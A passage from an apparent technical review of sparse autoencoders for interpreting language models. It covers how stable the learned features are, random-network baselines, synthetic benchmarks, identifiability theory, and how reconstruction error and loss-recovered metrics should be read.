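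The meaning of this disagreement is less clear. The unmatched latents could be noise, real features that each run finds or misses by chance, or different ways of dividing up the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues that supports the last explanation. According to their summary, the latents that change with the seed contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur from run to run. In that case, two SAEs would find the same region but describe it with different axes, much as a plane can be described with many different pairs of axes. SAEs would then be more useful for finding where a model represents a topic than for counting features, because the number of latents in the region would reveal little about the model.

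### The case for stable features

The main reply is that dictionaries do vary, but predictably. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model has a fixed set of features. They show that a small dictionary should then recover the most common features, and that larger dictionaries should keep these and add others. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and tested three predictions.

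First, the common latents should persist in larger dictionaries. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. Second, SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common to both, and between 26% and 59% of their directions matched. The researchers compared this with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Its directions mostly did not match at all between datasets, and at best 15% did.

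The third and most surprising prediction is that, if splitting is a side effect of limited room, general latents that disappear as a dictionary grows should come back when it grows further. Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. One word for the pair saves space, but when more words are available, separate words for the tree and the pavement are more efficient.

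As the dictionary grew, the best latent for detecting texts that begin with "a" got worse and then improved. Across three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), latents matched both general and specific categories best in the two largest dictionaries. The largest dictionary for one model had latents for food, potatoes and hash browns.

The dip for "a" vanished when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones. They suggest splitting may come mainly from forcing the SAE to use too few active latents. This fits the finding that absorption is worse in sparser SAEs. But Paulo and Belrose found that more active latents reduce agreement between seeds, so there may be no single setting that solves both problems.

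| Comparison | What differed | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose: Llama 3 8B, 131,072 latents | Random seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose: Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents | Random seed | 42% |
| Ghosh and colleagues: Gemma 2 2B | 50 million or 500 million activations | 29% (BatchTopK), 47% (ReLU) |
| Peng and colleagues: embedding models, 16,384 latents | Training texts | 26–59% |
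| Peng and colleagues: embedding models, 4,096 latents | Dictionary size | 69–73%, in every larger dictionary |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first three rows require both the encoder weights and the directions to match, while the last two require only the directions. Still, the two sides disagree less about the numbers than about what to compare them with. A figure of 30% or 40% is a failure compared with the nearly 100% expected if SAEs recovered a complete list of features, but it is strong evidence of something stable compared with the near-zero figure expected if their directions were arbitrary.

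Peng and colleagues' best result also concerns a small part of a large dictionary, since 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary they trained. The result is good evidence for a stable core of common features, but it doesn't show how many of the rare latents are stable. Nobody has yet repeated the test on the activations of a large chat model, where an SAE has to represent each token instead of whole texts.

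Other researchers have tried to make SAEs more stable by changing their design. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, consist of several nested dictionaries. Each dictionary adds latents to the next smaller one, and each has to reconstruct the activations by itself. A general latent in the smallest dictionary then can't stop firing on the word "short" just because a larger dictionary has a specific latent for it. This design reduced absorption considerably but made reconstruction slightly worse.

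Archetypal SAEs, developed for image models, reduce the dependence on seeds by requiring each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Separate runs then agree much more closely.

Both designs solve a practical problem, but neither shows that the resulting units are the model's own. In a Matryoshka SAE, the researcher chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, which influence which concepts count as general. Reproducibility would not show it either, because principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, and few people would call those directions the model's concepts.

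### Random networks as a control

All these comparisons assume that the latents describe something the model has learned. One way to check is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues made such a network by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer. The resulting dictionary had many latents for single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", and others the team could not interpret. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

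*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared the trained models with three random versions. One was the model before training. The other two had new random weights on a similar scale to the trained ones, and only one of these kept the trained token embeddings. Another control kept the trained weights but replaced the input with fresh noise at every token, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

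A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. To score a description, it read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks fell where the latent was active. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and only the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap in description scores between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which may be why the earlier test on one layer had shown such a clear difference.

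A random network can score well because it gives each word its own consistent vector. An SAE can find that vector, and a latent that responds only to the word "papers" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the random networks, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and those layers were the only place the researchers found latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

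Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score on automated interpretability is not enough to show that an SAE has found anything the model learned, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models, and they say explicitly that trained models have more complex and abstract latents.

Without a random baseline, finding that most latents in a dictionary have good descriptions is therefore weak evidence for a feature map. Other kinds of evidence are much less affected. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, which a detector for one token could not do. Steering results also still count as evidence, because a random network has no sensible output to steer. The board-game tests clearly separated trained models from random ones.

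### The number of latents as a choice of resolution

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have one, two and eleven latents for San Francisco. None of these is a wrong count of the model's San Francisco features, because the number of latents depends partly on the resolution researchers choose when they set the dictionary size and the sparsity.

Combining dictionaries does not remove the choice. In each of Paulo and Belrose's nine Pythia dictionaries, about 11,500 latents had no match in the others, so a combined list would contain more than 100,000 latents that appeared only once. That is over three times the total number of latents in any single dictionary. The longer list is closer to the truth if those latents are features that the other runs missed, but it counts the same information up to nine times if they are different divisions of the same subspaces.

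A statement that "the model has N features" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer, the dictionary with its size, sparsity and training data, and the rule for treating two latents as the same. This holds even if Peng and colleagues are right that a definite set of features exists, because in their theory a dictionary's size and training text determine which part of that set it recovers.

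## Theory and synthetic data: tests where the true features are known

Nobody has a correct list of a real model's features, so comparing dictionaries with each other can't show which of them is right. Some researchers instead work out mathematically when a correct list exists and what it would take to find it. Others build artificial activations from features they choose, train SAEs on those activations, and count how many of the chosen features the SAEs recover.

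### When sparse data have only one explanation

Mathematicians studied the question before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that under four conditions the original dictionary is the only possible one, apart from the order and scale of its entries. In these conditions, $k$ is the largest number of features present in any one activation.

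- With the true directions, no activation has two different descriptions that use at most $k$ features.
- Any competing dictionary has the same size and also uses at most $k$ entries per activation.
- The data contain enough examples of every possible set of $k$ features.
- The reconstruction is exact.

The third condition is demanding. One version of the theorem assumes $k+1$ examples of every set, which comes to about $10^{53}$ examples for 3,200 features with 20 present at a time. That many is sufficient but may not be necessary, so recovery could work with far fewer.

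Language-model activations may break all four conditions. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, the data contain only their sum, and no method can separate them. Dense features, which are present on a large share of tokens, raise the number of features per token and can put some tokens over the limit. SAEs also never reconstruct activations exactly.

Later theorems relax some of these conditions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) allows for noisy data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows for an unknown number of features, though it still limits how many can be present at once. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet such conditions.

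Even if there is only one right answer, an SAE's encoder may be too simple to express it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only for extreme sparsity, where almost every activation contains a single feature. With more features present, some shrink or vanish, as the French and legal features did in the earlier hand-worked example.

### Two dictionaries for the same data

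Suppose three-dimensional data contain one feature, with direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and varying strength. A TopK SAE that may use two latents per token can reconstruct these data in many ways. The table shows three of them for a token where the feature has strength 2.

| Dictionary | Directions of the active latents | Latent values | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(0.5,\ 0.866,\ 0)$ and $(0.5,\ -0.866,\ 0)$ | 2 and 2 | 4 |
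| B | $(0.5,\ 0,\ 0.866)$ and $(0.5,\ 0,\ -0.866)$ | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| C | $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 2 | 2 |

All three return exactly $(2, 0, 0)$, because the unwanted parts of the two latents in each of A and B cancel. Neither A nor B contains the true direction. The cosine similarity between any latent in A and any in B is only 0.25, so by the usual 0.7 rule no latent in A matches any in B.

Testing the latents one at a time would not reveal the problem. If a researcher sets one latent in A to zero, the reconstruction becomes $(1,\ \pm 1.73,\ 0)$ and the squared error is 4. Setting both to zero also gives an error of 4, so each latent looks as important as the whole feature.

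The construction comes from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Delisle and Tan (2026) proved that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct such data perfectly. Their proof assumes that the data lie on a single line in a space of at least three dimensions, that each token has at least two active latents, and that there is no penalty on the latents' values.

Some real activations lie nearly on a line. Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, one direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. They ranked each latent in their GPT-2 SAEs by how much removing it worsened the model's predictions. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of a random 50.

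In the example, dictionary C has the smallest sum of values, so an L1 penalty should favour it. Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, and the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. This tests the explanation well, but only for the roughly 1% of latents that rebuild the dominant direction. After the researchers removed that direction from the data, only 44% to 68% of all latents had a match in another run, about the same as before, so most of the disagreement between seeds must have another cause.

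### The wrong number of active latents

Dictionary A was possible because the SAE could use two latents where one was enough. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that allowing too few latents does more damage.

Suppose one feature is present on every token in a sample and a second, perpendicular feature is present on half of them. Both have strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent. A latent that points along the first feature leaves an average squared error of 0.5. A latent tilted towards the second feature, in the direction $(0.85, 0.53)$, leaves only 0.19. Training to minimize this error therefore favors the tilted latent, even though it doesn't correctly describe either feature.

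Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this in a toy model with five features, two of which were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, it moved away from that solution during training, and four of its latents picked up part of the fifth feature. When they made the fifth feature less likely to occur when the others were present, the four latents picked up a negative part of it instead. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together.

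In a larger toy model with 50 features, about 11 of them present at a time, the researchers compared two SAEs with an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had mixed latents and a squared error of 2.73, while the SAE they built from the true features had an error of 4.88. They also proved that whenever L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it whatever the starting point. The usual way to compare SAE designs, by reconstruction at equal L0, would therefore rank a perfect SAE below one with mixed latents.

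An L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. Training recovered the right features when L0 started too high and was lowered, but not when it started too low and was raised.

The true L0 is unknown in real models, so the researchers looked for a sign of mixed latents. Mixed latents share components, so their directions are more alike. In the toy models, the average similarity between latents was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents were also best at detecting labelled concepts when L0 was near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the Llama scaling sweep described earlier used 32.

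The figure of 200 is rough. For one Gemma layer, the similarity hardly changes over a wide range of L0, and the researchers trust their measure more for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one. There may also be no single best value, since an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

### Recovery rates on synthetic data

In these toy models, an SAE with the right L0 could recover every feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a harder case, with 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 present in each activation. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. In the strictest comparison, a feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

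| SAE design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With varied frequencies, all four explained about 71%, although one recovered around five times as many features as the others.

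When frequencies were equal, TopK recovered nearly all the features from the same kind of data, so the other designs failed to use information that was available in that setting. The features were still crowded. Theory requires the number of dimensions to be at least some constant times $k \ln(m/k)$, and for 20 of 3,200 features $k \ln(m/k)$ is about 101, so 100 dimensions is near the limit at best.

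The low recovery rates with varied frequencies are higher if each feature is weighted by how often it occurs. The researchers drew frequencies from about one in 16 samples down to one in 316,000, so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. A dictionary can therefore miss most features and still describe a large part of what is present on a typical token.

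In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used more realistic synthetic data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, correlations between features, and a hierarchy in which specific features occur only alongside general ones. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than there are features to represent.

Each latent's $F_1$ score measures how well it detects the feature it matches best. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the true labels. This average does not measure coverage, which is at most a quarter of the features with 4,096 latents.

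Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but some of the worst latents. They choose their active latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well because they had learned to exploit the accidental overlap between directions. A more powerful encoder can therefore make the feature map worse, as Bricken and colleagues feared when they chose a simple one.

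### Features that are curves or surfaces

All these tests treat a feature as a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges its activations for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours along smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

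*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath, asks what such features do to a growing dictionary. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space. Absorption and superposition violate these assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge, but with them the total loss becomes a simple sum:

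$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents the SAE uses for it, $L_i$ is its remaining loss, and $N$ is the dictionary size. Training then amounts to assigning each latent to the feature where it reduces the loss most.

If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, each feature needs only one latent. The best dictionary of $N$ latents then covers the $N$ most common features, which is consistent with Anthropic's frequency threshold.

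By contrast, when the researchers trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, because each latent could specialise in a shorter arc. An SAE with 24 latents tiled the circle with 24 directions. If extra latents for a common feature keep lowering the loss in this way, an SAE may keep refining that feature instead of learning a rare one.

Which option wins depends on two exponents. Suppose that the frequency of the $i$th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The benefit of one more latent on the same feature then shrinks roughly as $n^{-(1+\beta)}$. The number of features found, $D(N)$, follows one of two laws:

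$$D(N) \propto N \ \ \text{if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}} \ \ \text{if } \beta < \alpha$$

In the first regime, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. In the second, the share of latents that find new features falls towards zero. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, ten times as many latents find only about 4.5 times as many features. A single curved feature can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

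Michaud and colleagues could not determine which regime real SAEs are in. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents of a few Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they were active, and found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents between −0.57 and −0.74. They inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This seems to be a mistake, because the exponent in their own formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be between −0.43 and −0.26. Since $\beta$ is positive, these SAEs would be in the harmless regime. The estimate is weak either way, because absorption and tiling can make the frequencies of latents differ from those of features.

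Their estimate of $\beta$ depends on the shape of the manifold. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the feature varied in strength as well as position, additional latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. The researchers consider this case more realistic and see it as the best argument against the harmful regime.

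They also looked for direct signs of tiling, which should produce many nearly parallel latents. Gemma Scope SAEs contained few. In one with 262,000 latents, the latents with a nearly identical neighbour were paired with a dead one, so the pairs were not dividing up a curve. An SAE for the image model Inception v1 had many more close neighbours, but these may just be duplicates.

Even if rare features are not missed, manifolds make features harder to count. In synthetic data, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs sometimes cover a manifold with a small fixed group of latents, sometimes tile it with latents that each cover one region, and often do both. The small group appeared most clearly when the number of active latents was right. A feature map may therefore list one manifold, such as a circle, as two entries, a dozen, or a mix of overlapping entries. Different runs can also divide the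 same circle at different points.

### A theory that guarantees recovery

The most optimistic theory comes from Peng and colleagues, whose tests on embedding models supported a stable core of common features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, and that the features' directions are distinct enough to recover their strengths. If every set of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, the list is unique in the strong sense that any smaller dictionary describing all the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

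Their main theorem concerns SAEs that are too small and only approximately accurate. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where the features are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. In words, a feature must be more common than all the features beyond the $m$th put together, by some fixed factor. The SAE also has to use the correct $K$ and come close to the lowest possible loss, and no feature may occur only in the company of another.

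This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. If frequencies fall as $i^{-1.5}$, the number of features it covers grows as the cube root of the dictionary size, so doubling that number takes a dictionary eight times as large. If they fall as $i^{-1}$ (Zipf's law), it covers almost no features until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full list. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery than this in simulations, and they expect that stronger theorems are possible. A proof checker has verified their theorems, so any doubt is about the assumptions.

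A separate theorem covers general features that accompany specific ones, as "starts with S" accompanies "short". In this case the directions are no longer unique, because some of the general direction can be moved into the specific latent. The theorem does guarantee a latent that is active on the right inputs.

The theory also implies that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude used too few latents per token. On this view, the San Francisco latents point in similar directions because each still contains a shared component that a better SAE would separate. In the researchers' own SAEs, the typical similarity between latents for different word beginnings fell from 0.14 to 0.01 as the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 latents. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many active latents, so either change could explain the drop.

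### From synthetic data to real models

If a researcher makes every activation by adding up a few directions, an SAE that finds those directions provides no evidence that language models work the same way, because the researcher built that structure into the data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failures are more informative. SAEs struggle even when the features are linear by design, so at least part of the fault lies with the SAEs. This weakens the common defence that SAEs struggle on real models because features there are not exactly linear.

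That argument is better evidence that a problem exists than of how large it is. Matryoshka SAEs were among the worst designs on Korznikov and colleagues' data but the best on *SynthSAEBench*, which includes the kind of hierarchy they were built for. A recovery rate of 9% or 43% on synthetic data is therefore not an estimate for Claude or Gemma. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they are correlated, so nobody can choose realistic settings for the synthetic data. Rare features are especially poorly represented. The rarest feature in *SynthSAEBench* has a base frequency of one in 2,000 samples, while most of the concepts missing from Anthropic's largest dictionary occurred less than once in 12 million tokens.

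A synthetic result is more relevant if it predicts something researchers can check on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues tested their finding that good scores can hide poor recovery in this way. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three versions in which they kept part of the SAE at or near its random starting values. They froze the latents' directions in the first version and the encoder weights in the second. In the third, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

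The restricted SAEs did almost as well as the fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of automated descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting labelled concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge. Explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85. The researchers conclude that none of these scores is proof that an SAE has found the model's features.

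The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Such a latent is much closer to the feature than a random direction would be, which may be why it scores well. It would still fail the 0.8 test for recovery that the researchers used on synthetic data, a test that nobody can run on a real model because its true features are unknown.

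## Measuring what the map leaves unexplained

Researchers can measure what an SAE fails to reproduce even without a list of true features. They replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They also look for patterns in the reconstruction error, which give some idea of whether a larger dictionary would reduce it.

### The substitution test

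Researchers run the model on ordinary text and, at one layer, replace each activation $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which the later layers then use. They usually measure the damage by the increase in cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 2.2 means about 11%.

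Explained variance weights errors of the same size equally, whereas this test counts an error only if it affects the later layers. The two measures often move together. When Gao and colleagues varied the dictionary size with the number of active latents fixed, the increase in loss followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error. This relationship broke down when they changed the number of active latents after training.

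*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, describes mid-layer SAEs whose explained variance increased with scale, while the models behaved worse when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced their activations. The log attributes the higher scores to changes in the variance of the activations, which is the denominator in explained variance. These results are preliminary and do not establish a scaling law.

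Cross-entropy loss also misses some changes, because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. If a model gives that token a 30% probability both before and after the substitution, its loss stays the same, even if the other 70% moves from sensible alternatives to nonsense. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Gao and colleagues also measured, compares the probabilities of all tokens, so it would reflect the change.

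### Why "98% recovered" flatters an SAE

A loss increase of 0.2 is hard to judge by itself, so many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the whole activation set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed about the text, including which words are in it.

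Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the SAE, and 12 with the layer zeroed. The SAE recovers $(12 - 2.2)/(12 - 2.0)$, or 98%, of the loss added by zeroing the layer. But guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.5, so the zeroed model does worse than chance, and even a poor reconstruction would score well against it.

Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much training compute a smaller model would need to reach the same loss. This scale is stricter because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Suppose that models of the same family as the invented one follow

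$$L(C) = 1.5 + 0.5\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.15}$$

where $C$ is a model's training compute and $C_0$ is the original model's. Setting $L(C)$ to 2.2 gives

$$\frac{C}{C_0} = \left(\frac{2.2 - 1.5}{0.5}\right)^{-1/0.15} \approx 0.11$$

The model with the SAE in place therefore predicts text about as well as one trained with 11% of the compute.

| Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
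|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 90% | 0.07% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 1% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 11% |
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 53% |

The real figures for GPT-4 are close to the third row. When the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations at a single layer, the model recovered 98.2% of the loss, but its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The conversion requires a loss curve for smaller models of the same kind, which OpenAI had for GPT-4 but outside researchers often lack. It is also sensitive to the curve's shape. If the floor in the example were 1.8 instead of 1.5, with the normal loss still at 2.0, the same SAE would be equivalent to 1% of the compute instead of 11%.

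A perfect score would not guarantee a useful map. The model's own coordinates reproduce every activation exactly, so they would score 100% while explaining nothing. Effective compute therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how well people can describe the latents, which Gao and colleagues evaluate separately.

Some of the loss gap comes from how researchers train SAEs. The standard objective minimizes squared error, which does not measure how later layers use an activation. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a brief extra round of training on both KL divergence and squared error significantly narrows the gap. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead adapts the language model to its SAE. Neither method adds latents to the dictionary, so a narrower gap does not necessarily mean that the map covers more concepts. Adapting the model also leaves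 the SAE describing a slightly different model from the original.

### Comparing SAE errors with random errors

In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions of GPT-2 activations with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more, which suggested that SAEs make errors in the directions that most affect the model's output.

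In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed the result but questioned the comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a uniformly random error lies mostly in directions that the model hardly uses. They built more realistic errors from the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They also tried the difference between two real activations, which is a combination of true features if the linear representation hypothesis holds.

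Both kinds of realistic error generally changed predictions by about as much, on average, as the SAE did. The match was nearly exact at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, for reasons that remain unclear.

SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful in a fair comparison. This is only mildly reassuring, because it also suggests that the errors contain information the model uses. If they were only noise that later layers ignore, they should have done less damage than the realistic errors.

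The size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to its effect on the model's predictions. End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, generally have large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little.

### Two parts of the reconstruction error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the errors of 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked how much of the error a simple linear map could predict from the original activation. Leaving out a constant offset, this splits the error in two:

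$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r(x)$$

The matrix $B$ gives the best linear prediction of the error, so $Bx$ is the linear part and $r(x)$ is the nonlinear part. The researchers fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

The linear part typically accounted for about half of the variation in the error, though this ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even more predictable, with a linear readout of the activation explaining 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

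A missing latent produces linear error. If a dictionary lacks one feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, the error is that feature's part of the activation, which equals the projection of the activation onto the feature's direction.

The French contract token from the hand-worked example has nonlinear error instead. The SAE in that example perfectly reconstructs a token that has only the French feature or only the legal feature. If the error were a linear function of the input, the error on the combined token would be the sum of those two errors, which is zero. The actual error is $(0,\ 0.866)$, even though the dictionary has a correct latent for every feature.

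Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with a similar L0 at the middle layers of both Gemma models, and found that the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. As an invented example, suppose a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, split evenly between the linear and nonlinear parts. If a larger dictionary cuts the linear part from 15% to 5%, the total falls to 20%, and three-quarters of that is nonlinear.

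If the trend continues, making the dictionary wider will never remove the nonlinear part. The researchers' curve for the total error also levels off somewhat above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain too. At other layers the nonlinear part fell a little with dictionary size, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Allowing more active latents also reduced the nonlinear part.

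The researchers then tested whether the nonlinear part contains features that the SAE has not learned. They took one SAE with 16,000 latents, for which the two parts of the error were about equal in size, and trained new SAEs on each part.

| | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a larger dictionary at middle layers | Shrinks | Roughly constant |
| Variance that a new SAE leaves unexplained | 54% | 59% |
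| Accuracy of automated descriptions of the new latents | About 5 points higher | About 5 points lower |
| Effect on the model's loss | In proportion to its size, or slightly more | In proportion to its size |

Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer unlearned features. The differences support this conclusion, but they are small. A new SAE could still explain 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part, compared with 46% for the linear part, so the nonlinear part may well contain some features too. The last row also shows that the nonlinear part matters, since adding it back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

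A better encoder did not help much. The researchers kept the SAEs' learned directions but used a slower search to choose the active latents. In the contract example, such a search could find the legal latent and remove the error. On Gemma 2 9B, the slower search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Most of the nonlinear error at that layer must therefore come from something other than the encoder.

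*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possible reasons for imperfect reconstruction: poor training, too few active latents, dense information that a sparse code handles badly, or a mistake in the basic assumptions. The encoder test counts against one kind of poor training. Reconstruction improves with more active latents, which fits both the explanation that there were too few and the explanation that some information is dense, so the measurements so far don't show which reasons apply.

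### Features spread over several layers

All these tests concern one layer at a time, but a model may spread a feature across several layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, each computing part of the same feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) discuss this cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

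Suppose the MLPs in layers 10 and 11 each add 0.5 to a feature whose full strength is 1. An SAE on the output of layer 10's MLP receives only half the feature, and if its threshold is 0.6, it fails to detect it. The residual stream after layer 11 contains the whole feature. This is partly why Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream for their map of Claude 3 Sonnet. But an SAE on the residual stream between the two layers would still receive only half the feature.

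Separate maps of each layer can also count one feature many times. In a hypothetical example from the crosscoder study, two features persist through five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three layers. SAEs at each layer would need 13 latents to represent these three features.

A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several layers, with a separate direction for each latent at each layer. One crosscoder trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model made better use of each latent than 18 separate SAEs did, but at large budgets it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. Most of its latents were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side, and many changed direction from layer to layer.

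Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but the researchers note that a model could also produce it by computing a feature at one layer and amplifying it at the next. *fmxcoders* reports that although the directions in standard crosscoders have similar lengths across many layers, only one or two layers on average effectively determine whether a latent is active. A latent that seems to span the whole model may therefore detect something in only a small part of it.

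### Error nodes and replacement models

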